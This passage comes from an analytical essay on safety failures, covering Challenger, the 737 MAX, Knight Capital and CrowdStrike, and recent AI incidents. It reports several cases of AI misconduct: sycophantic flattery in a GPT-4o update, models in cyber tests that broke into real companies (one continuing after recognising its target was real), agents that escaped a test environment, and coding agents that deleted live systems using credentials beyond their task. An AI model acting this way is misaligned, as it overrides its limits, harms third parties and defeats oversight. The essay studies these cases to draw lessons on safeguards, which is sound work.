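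*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) lists four conditions for this process, drawn from the work of Vaughan and Sidney Dekker. One is production pressure, which makes safety checks look like obstacles. The Challenger launch had already been delayed several times, and Boisjoly told the commission that he felt management was under a lot of pressure to go ahead.

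Another condition is reassurance from past success. Mulloy cited 24 successful flights, but that is too few to rule out a failure rate as high as 12%. The 14 reactor crews at Halden were likewise too few to rule out a high failure rate. Feynman compared the reasoning to Russian roulette, in which surviving one turn is no evidence that the next is safer.

Vaughan used the term "structural secrecy" for information getting lost between departments without anyone hiding it. After the cold flight of January 1985, Thiokol wrote an 18-page analysis concluding that low temperature made leaks more likely. By the time it reached NASA's top-level review, it was a one-page chart that did not mention temperature. That December, Marshall asked Thiokol to close long-standing problems. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer who was still working on the O-ring problem, proposed closing it. When the commission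 asked him why, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Staff then recorded the problem as closed, which Mulloy said was a mistake, and the launch constraint did not come up at *Challenger*'s readiness review.

The last condition is weakened oversight. At Marshall, the head of reliability and quality assurance reported to the director in charge of developing the hardware. NASA's chief engineer, who was responsible for safety across the agency, had a staff of 20. Only two of them worked on the shuttle's reliability and quality, one for a quarter of his time and the other for a tenth. According to the Presidential Commission, nobody thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference.

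These conditions describe *Challenger* well, but they are common. Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found the same dynamics in all five industries it covered. They acknowledge that their own cases cannot show how often the conditions lead to failure, because all of them were disasters. Showing that would require comparing them with companies that were under the same pressure and had no accident.

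### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with Airbus's new A320neo. Designing a new aircraft would have taken longer and cost more, so Boeing put larger engines on the existing 737. If regulators accepted the MAX as a variant of the 737, airlines could avoid expensive simulator training for their pilots. The new engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when it rose too steeply.

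MCAS began as a minor system for rare situations. It acted only if two kinds of sensor agreed, and it could move the horizontal part of the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later extended it to low-speed flight, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and let it act on a single sensor that measured the angle between the nose and the airflow. Engineers judged each change acceptable, but together the changes allowed one faulty sensor to bring the aircraft down, as happened to a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

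*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes how Boeing justified the design to regulators partly by citing the good record of a similar system on a military tanker, the KC-46. But the tanker's version took readings from two sensors, so its record was poor evidence about a version that relied on one.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had to certify the aircraft, delegated much of the safety analysis to Boeing employees. In 2020, a US House committee found that FAA managers had overruled FAA engineers who raised concerns. The committee also reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation in a simulator and had considered the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. An outside reviewer with both figures could have questioned that assumption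 before the aircraft carried passengers.

There is a reasonable case for delegation, since Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft better than anyone at the FAA, and flying became much safer over the decades in which the agency relied on manufacturers' staff. But delegation is weak when those staff answer to managers with a deadline, or when a system changes after the regulator has formed its view of it. The MAX is a less typical case of normalization of deviance than *Challenger*, because Boeing made most of its compromises on MCAS before the aircraft entered service, while NASA's managers saw damaged O-rings come back from flight after flight.

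### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and explained the decision in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small share of users in a trial seemed to like it. But some of the company's expert testers had said the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, so its managers had to weigh good results against an impression that nobody could quantify. They launched the update, and OpenAI later called this the wrong decision. It had also begun to use people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, and it thought this might have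 contributed to the sycophancy, since people often rate agreeable answers highly. If so, the user trial had the same weakness, because it also relied on what people liked.

The testers were in a position similar to Boisjoly's, because the lack of a measurement counted against them even though it was the company that had not made it. But the error was much easier to undo than a shuttle launch, since OpenAI could restore the old model within days. That is a good reason to accept weaker evidence before releasing a chatbot update, as long as someone is watching for harm and the harm can be reversed. Restoring the old model would not help a user who had stopped taking medication at the chatbot's encouragement.

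OpenAI said it would start treating problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and user trials looked good. This puts more of the burden of proof on those who want to launch.

### Whether AI laboratories show the same conditions

Barkett and colleagues argue that the companies building the most capable AI systems meet all four conditions. They compete with each other, and the United States competes with China, so safety work looks like a delay. Developers treat good test results and uneventful releases as evidence that the next, more capable model will be safe too. Safety researchers work apart from the people who decide on releases, and several have resigned in public, complaining that products came before safety. The companies also write, apply and enforce most of their own safety policies, which the paper compares to Boeing's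 role in certifying the MAX.

The evidence for these claims is uneven. Competition is clear, but resignations come from people who were unhappy, and they don't show how often managers listened to a safety team and delayed a release. "Erosion" of oversight is also an odd description of an industry that has never had much independent oversight. The paper acknowledges that it has no conclusive proof. It also says that AI companies are more aware of such risks than NASA or Boeing was at a comparable stage, but that awareness is probably not enough.

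Their most useful proposal is a way to tell the normalization of deviance from ordinary learning. If a company is learning, we would expect its safety policy to change when it gets new information about safety, whereas if deviance is becoming normal, we would expect the policy to loosen in response to competition. Two decisions in 2026 give some idea of how this test would work.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. A condition that depends on competitors' progress is close to what normalization predicts. A serious argument for the condition is that a company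 that stops alone may only let less careful ones take the lead. Anthropic also made the change openly, whereas Mulloy's waivers never reached his superiors. But the argument would hold at any level of danger, so it doesn't indicate when the company would stop if its rivals did not.

OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence to the contrary. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the model's public release, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI stopped a commercially valuable launch because of a test result, as we would expect if it had learned from earlier incidents. But it made the decision under close public scrutiny, two months after its agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. NASA was also careful after *Challenger*, grounding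 the shuttle for 32 months, but in 2003 it lost *Columbia* to damage from falling insulating foam, a problem that its managers had gradually come to accept. OpenAI's response to a similar test result after a long period without incidents would be better evidence of whether it has learned.

### What a manager can do

A company can set its launch criteria before anyone is under pressure to meet a deadline. NASA did this before the Challenger launch, but its criteria had gaps and not all of them were binding. It had no limit for O-ring temperature, so Mulloy, its booster manager, could correctly say that the launch broke no rule. On the morning of the launch, an inspection crew measured about 8°F on part of the right-hand booster but did not report it, because there was no criterion for surface temperature. The weather where ships would recover the boosters did not meet NASA's criterion, but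 that criterion was only advisory and the programme manager went ahead.

Launch criteria therefore need to be binding and to cover conditions nobody foresaw. A simple way to cover such conditions is to delay by default any launch that would go beyond what has been tested. That rule would have stopped the *Challenger* launch without anyone having to prove that the O-rings would fail. For AI systems, Barkett and colleagues recommend releasing a model in stages and requiring positive evidence of safety before each stage. But small early stages can miss rare harms. If 1,000 people use a model and none comes to serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 0.3%, or 300,000 people among 100 million users.

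Another option is to give a safety team the power to veto a launch. The best evidence for this comes from SUBSAFE, a programme the US Navy set up in 1963 after losing the submarine *Thresher*. No submarine may dive until it is certified, and certification requires the agreement of technical and safety staff who do not answer to the project's manager. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told Congress in 2003 that the Navy had lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. It had lost only one since, and that one had not been certified. Submarines improved in other ways over the same period, so the programme may not be the only reason losses fell.

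A veto is weaker when the people who hold it depend on those who want to launch. Thiokol in effect had a veto on the night of the teleconference, since Hardy had said he would not launch against its advice. But NASA was Thiokol's customer, and the commission concluded that Thiokol's managers gave way to accommodate it. A safety team with a veto may instead be too cautious, because people will blame it for an accident but rarely for a needless delay. One compromise is to let the board of directors overrule a veto, but not the manager responsible for the launch date.

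Outside auditors could check whether such a team is really independent. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits that cover how an AI company makes its safety decisions as well as how its models perform. Auditors would see internal records and interview staff. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that already assess AI models and could gain from demand for these audits. The paper acknowledges that the most rigorous kind of audit, which could rule out deception by the company, is not yet feasible.

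An organization can also require managers to answer dissent in writing. This might have helped Ray, whose objections to the joint went unanswered in 1978 and 1979. But when a review committee asked in 1980 for full-scale tests of the joint at temperatures from 40 to 90°F, NASA replied in writing that tests already done or planned were enough. And in its final fax on the night before the launch, Thiokol wrote that colder O-rings would be harder and take longer to seal, then recommended launching. A written answer creates a record, but it may do little to change the decision unless someone outside the project has to accept it. The requirement would be more useful if managers also had to state what evidence would make them delay a launch.

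The easiest measure is the premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein described in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). Before a launch, team members imagine that the project has failed badly, and each writes down reasons why. Being asked for reasons makes it easier for people to criticise a plan when they would otherwise hesitate. Klein cited a 1989 experiment as showing that this kind of exercise makes people 30% better at identifying the reasons for future outcomes. But participants in that experiment explained imagined events, so it did not test whether they could foresee real ones. In a later experiment by Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), people who did a premortem on a plan for a flu epidemic lost more confidence in it than people who criticised it in other ways. Lower confidence is useful only if the plan is bad, and neither experiment tested whether premortems improve real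 launches.

Even so, a premortem takes only an hour or two, and it is most useful early, while the launch criteria can still be changed. Six months before the accident, Boisjoly had warned that a shuttle could be lost, and engineers already suspected that cold was part of the problem. If NASA had asked them then to imagine that a shuttle had exploded and explain why, they might well have named a cold launch. NASA could have added a temperature limit to the criteria before doing so meant delaying a launch.

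## Configuring a system and changing it while it runs

Engineers keep changing a system after managers approve its launch. They update its software, add machines, issue passwords and change what each user may alter, often several times a day. Any of these changes can create a misconfiguration, a setting, permission or connection that differs from what the people responsible believe it to be.

A B-17 pilot who raised the wheels instead of the flaps found out within seconds, and he damaged one aircraft. An engineer who gets a setting wrong often sees no problem at first, because the system works normally until conditions arise in which the setting matters. By then she may have copied it to thousands of machines, which can all fail together before anyone can work out why.

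### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its software made more than 4 million unintended trades in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated, and its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to one server that a technician had missed.

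Knight used a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. The program still contained Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg used a counter to determine when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. After this change, Power Peg would send orders without stopping if anything switched it on again.

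In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a new scheme at the New York Stock Exchange. Knight's programmers wrote code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. Starting on 27 July, technicians installed the new code on a few servers at a time, but one technician did not copy it to one of the program's eight servers. Knight had no written procedure for a second technician to check the work, and nobody checked it. The same flag then started the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

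The scheme began on 1 August. From about 8 a.m., Knight's system sent staff 97 emails reporting the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server turned 212 customer orders into millions of trades, an average of about 19,000 per order.

Senior staff noticed almost at once that a large position was building up. But their monitoring screen did not show the firm's trading limits or give automatic warnings, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The account holding the position had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it, so the system kept trading while Knight's technology team looked for the fault. In one attempt to fix it, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, and those servers began running Power Peg too.

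The missed server was probably a lapse, but the repair was a mistake in Reason's sense. Undoing the latest change is often a sensible response to sudden trouble. It failed here because incoming orders still carried the flag, which started Power Peg in the old code. Reverting to an earlier version is safe only if everything that depends on the version is reverted too.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

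CrowdStrike sells security software that runs in the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system, where one error can crash the whole computer. The company frequently sends out small updates with rules describing suspicious behavior, and it classes these rules as configuration data, not code. Microsoft's certification process tests each new version of the software with the rules that exist at the time, so it does not cover rules that CrowdStrike writes later.

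In February 2024 CrowdStrike introduced a new type of rule. According to the company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the definition listed 21 pieces of information for a rule to examine, but the software supplied only 20. Nobody noticed the mismatch for five months because the early rules had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st place. The software therefore never had to look at the missing value. CrowdStrike's 12 automated test cases also used a wildcard there.

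On 19 July CrowdStrike released a rule that required a real value in the 21st place. The software tried to read that value, which did not exist, and Windows crashed. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that more than 8 million computers were affected, many of which kept restarting and crashing. The number of computers online did not return to about 99% of its usual level until 29 July.

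CrowdStrike had a program that checked new rules before release, and it passed this one because the rule matched the definition, which listed 21 values. The people who wrote the rule and the program that checked it both relied on that definition, which was wrong. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several safeguards or copies of a system at once. The same thing can happen when a second operator reads the first one's notes and repeats her error.

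### AI tests with an open internet connection

AI developers test how well their models can break into computers, partly to decide what safeguards the models need. In Anthropic's tests, a model had to find a piece of information hidden in a fictional company's network. The model was told in its prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. In some tests it did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an Israeli security firm that supplied the test environments.

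*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that models broke into the real systems of three organisations during six runs. Anthropic found these incidents in July 2026, when it reviewed 141,006 past runs after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. In four of the six runs, a model broke into the same company, whose web address matched the name of a fictional target, and gained access to a database of real records. In another run, a model published a malicious software package that 15 real computers downloaded and ran, which gave it access to a security company's systems. In the sixth, a model broke into a third organisation's application.

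The false belief that the tests were offline weakened several defences. Anthropic had switched off the safeguards that normally accompany its released models to measure what the models could do. It acknowledges that this is safe only if the test environment is properly contained, and says that watching the logs during the tests would have exposed the problem sooner. The prompt also made the models less cautious by giving them a reason to treat real computers as fictional. One model, Mythos 5, wrote early in its run that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, then concluded that it was in a simulation.

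The open connection only partly explains the incidents. In all four runs against the first company, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that its target was real and carried on. A newer internal model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure to give its models the right aims. It has a commercial interest in that view because it sells the models, but it also published the evidence against it and was discussing an outside review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

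By November 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google had all disclosed hacking incidents in tests that Irregular oversaw. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure that month, Bloomberg reported, and said that staff had not set up the "isolation guards" as intended. The four competitors had relied on the same supplier, so an error there could affect all of them. Lahav has published few technical details, so outsiders cannot tell whether the same setting was wrong in every case or how much time pressure contributed.

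He also said that the fix was "very straightforward" and took less than a day. That is plausible, but how easily an error can be fixed is a poor guide to how serious it was. Copying the new code to Knight's eighth server would have been easy too. The hard part was noticing the problem, and by Anthropic's account the earliest incidents dated from April, about three months before anyone found them.

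Better configuration would have prevented Anthropic's incidents, but in OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, the agents got out of their test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. A company therefore also has to plan for a model that can defeat a correct configuration.

### Why six in 141,006 is not a safe error rate

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. That is well below the human error probabilities used for reactor crews, which start at one in 1,000 for a simple action. However, it is an average over tests with very different risks. Anthropic reviewed runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, but did not say how many had an open connection. A run on a machine isolated from the internet could not have reached a real company, so counting it lowers the error rate without showing how a model behaves when the connection is open.

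Suppose a developer carries out 1,000 runs in each of 100 test environments, and six of the 100,000 runs break into a real company. If every run had the same independent chance of doing this, another 10,000 runs would produce 0.6 incidents on average. But if all six came from a single environment with an open connection, the rate there is six in 1,000. Another 10,000 runs in that environment would produce about 60 incidents, while the same number in sealed environments would produce none. The overall rate is six in 100,000 in both cases, but the developer can't use it to forecast the next 10,000 runs without knowing which environment they will use.

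A shared fault also undermines calculations about backup safeguards. Suppose the isolation of a test fails one time in 1,000, and the staff monitoring it miss a break-in one time in 1,000. If these failures are independent, both happen one time in a million. But if one isolation failure in 20 has a cause that also makes the staff miss the break-in, such as a mistaken belief that the test is offline, both happen about one time in 20,000. That is about 50 times as often, even though each safeguard is as reliable as before.

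The review still suggests that break-ins were rare across the tests Anthropic was then running, and it found three incidents that the company had missed. But more runs in the same environments would mainly improve the estimate of how models behave there. To learn how often people set up tests incorrectly, a developer would have to count the environments and check each one. The rate of break-ins could also rise without any new human error, because a more capable model may be more likely to find and use an open connection.

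### Agents with too much access

In Anthropic's tests, a connection was misconfigured. Two other incidents involved permissions, the settings that determine what a person or program may read, change or delete.

In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, let an AI coding agent called Kiro change a live system. According to The Standard, the Financial Times reported that the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted a service for 13 hours. Amazon replied that the event affected only a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of its 39 regions, and blamed "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected".

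Amazon's account does not contradict the newspaper's description of what the agent did. TechRadar's *Recent AWS outages blamed on AI tools* reports that, according to the FT's sources, the agent had the same permissions as human staff but worked without the approval they would normally need. Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand and, according to The Decoder, said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Amazon is right that the permission was too broad whoever used it. But an agent trying to finish a task may use whatever access it finds, while an engineer can hold an excessive permission for years without using it.

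This seems to have happened at PocketOS, a small company whose software handles bookings and payments for car-rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, described in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* how a coding agent deleted the company's live database in nine seconds on 24 April 2026. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. It found that a credential did not match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. In an unrelated file it found a token, a password for use by programs. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave full control of the company's hosting account.

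Backups on the same volume were lost with the database. The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the firms had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old copy and spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the rest from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway, the hosting company, later recovered the data.

Railway's handling of deletions had caused trouble before. A customer who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion sent directly by a program took effect immediately. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident, a customer reported deleting the wrong live database with the same type of command. A Railway employee replied in the thread, antjanlaban's *Postgress volume lost* (2026), that such deletions were permanent and had no grace period. As far as the post shows, a person made that error without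 an AI agent.

### Testing settings and limiting permissions

The AWS case is too thinly documented to show which safeguards would have worked. For the other four, the table gives a rough judgement.

| Safeguard | Knight Capital | CrowdStrike | Anthropic's tests | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing the setting itself | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Least privilege | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Staged rollout | Tried, without effect | Yes | Unlikely | No |
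| Delayed deletion | No | No | No | Yes |
| Second person's approval | Probably | Unlikely | Only with a test | Yes, if the deletion had to wait |
| Checklist | Probably | Only with a test | Only with a test | Unlikely |

Testing the setting itself would have helped in every case, because people had relied on a wrong description of it. Anthropic's prompt said there was no internet access, CrowdStrike's definition listed 21 values, and Crane thought his token was for web addresses. Anthropic could have had a program try to reach an outside address from each test machine and cancel the test if the program got through. The company says that checking all the routes to the internet beforehand would have helped.

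A test is useful only if it reproduces the conditions in which the setting matters. CrowdStrike tested its new type of rule, but always with a wildcard that concealed the fault. It now tests every field with a real value. A test result also goes out of date with the next change, so a program should repeat the test before each run instead of relying on someone to remember.

Least privilege means giving each person or program only the permissions its task requires. If Crane's token had allowed changes only to web addresses, the agent could not have used it to delete the database. Crane said the agent already had written rules against destructive actions, but those worked only if the model followed them. A limit on the token would have been an interlock, effective even if the model ignored the rules.

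Narrow permissions are inconvenient. An engineer repairing a failed service at night may need access that nobody foresaw, and if getting it takes an hour, she has a good reason to keep a broad permission in reserve. A product's design can also encourage broad permissions. Crane complained that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replied for Railway that narrower tokens existed, but he conceded that the creation process did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest route gave too much access.

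An agent should also have its own account. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* cites Aaron Rose of the security company Check Point, who recommends separate accounts with minimal permissions and a live record of what each agent does. An agent that uses an engineer's account can do everything the engineer can, including things she would never ask it to do. But permissions can also be set wrongly, as they were at AWS. A company that relies on them should have the agent attempt a forbidden action on a copy of the system, where success would do no harm, and check that the attempt fails.

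### Staged rollout and delayed deletion

In a staged rollout, a company sends a change to a few machines, waits, and extends it only if nothing goes wrong. CrowdStrike began releasing its rules this way after July 2024 and gave customers some control over when they receive them. If the first stage had covered 1% of the machines that crashed, about 80,000 would have failed instead of more than 8 million. Even a few ordinary computers would probably have revealed the fault, because it crashed them so reliably.

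When a company releases security software or an AI model in stages, a small first stage can miss rare faults. With security software, waiting also leaves customers in the later stages unprotected against a new attack. A short first stage is therefore easier to justify than a slow rollout, since it would catch the worst crashes with little delay.

Knight installed its code in stages from 27 July, but the scheme that would use the new code did not begin until 1 August, so the earlier days could not show how the eight servers would handle the flagged orders. A staged installation is informative only if the machines use what has changed and someone checks the results before the next stage.

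Delayed deletion lets an operator undo a mistaken deletion. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended its 48-hour window to deletions made by programs and to the backups. In Perrow's terms, this loosens the coupling, because an operator has two days to reverse an error that took nine seconds. The delay helps only if someone notices the error in time. Crane noticed within minutes because his customers depended on the database, but a company might not miss an old archive for months. A backup should therefore also be kept where the same command cannot reach it.

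Delay cannot undo a leak of personal data or a completed trade. Knight needed an automatic limit that blocked further orders. The firm accumulated about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions in 45 minutes, or roughly $150 million a minute. At that average pace, a firm-wide limit of $100 million would have stopped the buildup in about 40 seconds. If the loss had been proportional to the positions, it would have been around $7 million. A limit set too low would sometimes halt legitimate trading, but the firm could have set one high enough to make that rare and still avoided most of the loss.

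### Second approvals and checklists

The SEC concluded that a written procedure requiring "a simple double-check" could have prevented Knight's loss. This is credible if the second technician looks at all eight servers. If she only reads the first technician's note that the installation is complete, her approval adds little because it depends almost entirely on his work. A program that compares the servers' files would be quicker and unaffected by fatigue, though someone would still have to give it the correct list of servers.

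After the December outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live AWS systems. Whether it introduced a similar rule in its retail business is disputed. The retail website had several outages in March 2026, and the Financial Times saw an internal note that listed AI-assisted changes as a factor. Ars Technica ran the headline *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), but Amazon told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers did not need such approval. Amazon also said that only one incident was related to AI and that none involved AI-written code. According to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, Amazon attributed that one incident to an engineer's action. If so, a reviewer who examined only AI-written code would have missed it.

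A checklist costs less than a second engineer. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the World Health Organization's (WHO) 19-item list in eight hospitals around the world. Staff confirmed aloud, for example, that they had the right patient and had counted the sponges. Deaths fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8%, and serious complications from 11% to 7%. The study compared about 3,700 patients before the change with about 4,000 after it, and had no control hospitals. Each hospital also had a local leader, training and management support, so the list may not account for all of the improvement.

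Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, studied the adoption of checklists across almost a whole province. In 101 hospitals, with over 100,000 operations both before and after adoption, deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant. The results are consistent with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise. Checklists may therefore have prevented some deaths in Ontario, but the results rule out anything close to the near-halving of deaths in the WHO study.

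How staff used the lists may explain part of the difference. Almost all of Ontario's large community hospitals later reported using them in 99% or 100% of operations. *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*, in The Hospitalist, reports that the safety researcher Lucian Leape doubted this in an editorial. In the WHO study, researchers recorded six safety steps separately, and staff completed all six for 34% of patients before the checklist was introduced and only 57% after. The two figures measure different things, but the gap gives some reason to distrust checklists that staff fill in about their own work.

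Other studies are inconclusive. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* includes a Scottish study that associated checklists with a 37% relative fall in deaths, but Scotland introduced them as part of a wider safety programme. A review of 25 studies, *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, found mixed results. Training and local support seem to matter, but no study described here separates their effect from the checklist's.

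For someone configuring an AI test, "Try to connect to an outside address and record the result" is a better checklist item than "Is the internet disconnected?" Irregular's and Anthropic's staff would both have answered yes to that question. The instruction requires them to check the connection, and a program can do it if they forget.

A checklist also tends to cover only the failure that prompted it. In October 2011 Knight ran a disaster-recovery test over a weekend, and on Monday one of its trading desks kept using the test data by mistake, which lost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight restricted that system and added a step to its disaster-recovery checklist to check the test data, but it did not ask whether its other systems could send wrong orders, and ten months later one of them did.

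## Supervising a system that is usually right

Someone usually has to watch a running system and step in if it goes wrong. In one respect, this job gets harder as the system improves. A supervisor who sees an error every few minutes stays alert and gets practice spotting them. If errors come once a month, she gets little practice and has good reason to expect that the next output will be fine.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

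Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why automating a job can make the remaining human part harder. She wrote mainly about industrial plants that run continuous processes, with some examples from aircraft.

Her argument starts with a designer who considers operators unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. But the designer can also make errors, and still leaves the operator every task that was too hard to automate. These tasks can be an arbitrary collection, and the designer may have given little thought to how one person will manage them.

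The operator then loses practice. An experienced operator brings a plant to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. Physical skills fade without use, so someone who was once good at running the plant may be a beginner again after years of watching it run itself. He still has to take over when something is wrong, which takes more skill than usual.

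Knowledge of the plant fades in the same way, because people learn how a process behaves by trying things and seeing what happens. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on skills their operators had learned by running plants by hand, which later operators would never have done. Operators who ran a plant by hand also knew its current state, and some came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who suddenly has to take over from an automated system starts without this knowledge.

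Monitoring has problems of its own, even though it may seem to need less skill. A company installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than a person, then asks a person to check that it is doing the job properly. The operator can't follow each decision as the computer makes it, so he can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Making him write down the readings doesn't guarantee his attention, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the largest investment in training operators.

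Her paper is mostly an argument from how the work is organised, with few measurements. Some of the argument also depends on how quickly the supervisor must act. An engineer may have an hour to review an AI agent's code, which a reactor operator doesn't have. But both find it difficult to check a machine that is faster or better than they are.

### Watching for rare events

Bainbridge wrote that nobody, however motivated, can keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. She cited Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist who had investigated why wartime radar operators missed submarines. Mackworth had volunteers spend two hours watching a pointer that moved around a blank dial in small, regular jumps. Occasionally it made a double jump, and they had to press a key. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than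 a quarter in each later half hour. Bainbridge's wording is too strong, since the volunteers still caught most of the double jumps after two hours, but missing a quarter would be unacceptable if each one were a submarine.

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they can take as long as they like. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues had volunteers search images resembling baggage X-rays for a target. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, the volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes one explanation, which is that people get used to answering "nothing there" and do so too quickly.

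The same thing happens to experts at work. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%.

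*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that Mackworth's signals were gone in a moment, while a mammogram stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. A request to approve an AI agent's command is more like a mammogram, because the reviewer has time to look. But she may not use that time if nearly every earlier request was harmless.

### Automation bias in experiments

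When a computer helps the observer look for problems, automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. In an omission error, the observer misses a problem because the computer gave no warning. In a commission error, the observer follows the computer's wrong advice even though other evidence contradicts it.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, tested 80 students in a basic flight simulator. All of them had instruments that were always correct, and half also had a computer that monitored the aircraft and recommended actions. When the computer failed to report an event, students with the computer responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the computer gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65% of the time, although the instruments showed that it was wrong.

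*Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, a report on this research, found that the computer also modestly improved performance on events it handled correctly. Suppose the improvement was three percentage points. An aid that lowers performance by 38 points whenever it fails would still do more good than harm if it failed in fewer than about one event in 14. Most automated aids fail less often than that, so removing them is seldom the right choice. But this calculation assumes that all events matter equally, and the result would be different if the aid tended to fail on the most dangerous ones.

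In a related experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews made omission and commission errors as often as people working alone. Teaching people about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. A plausible reason is that advice can remind someone to check it, but nothing prompts a check when the system fails to give a warning.

Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots who felt responsible for how they used the automation double-checked more and made fewer errors. But the researchers' attempts to make pilots feel accountable had no significant effect. Careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel responsible.

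### Doctors working with AI

Experience gives some protection against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

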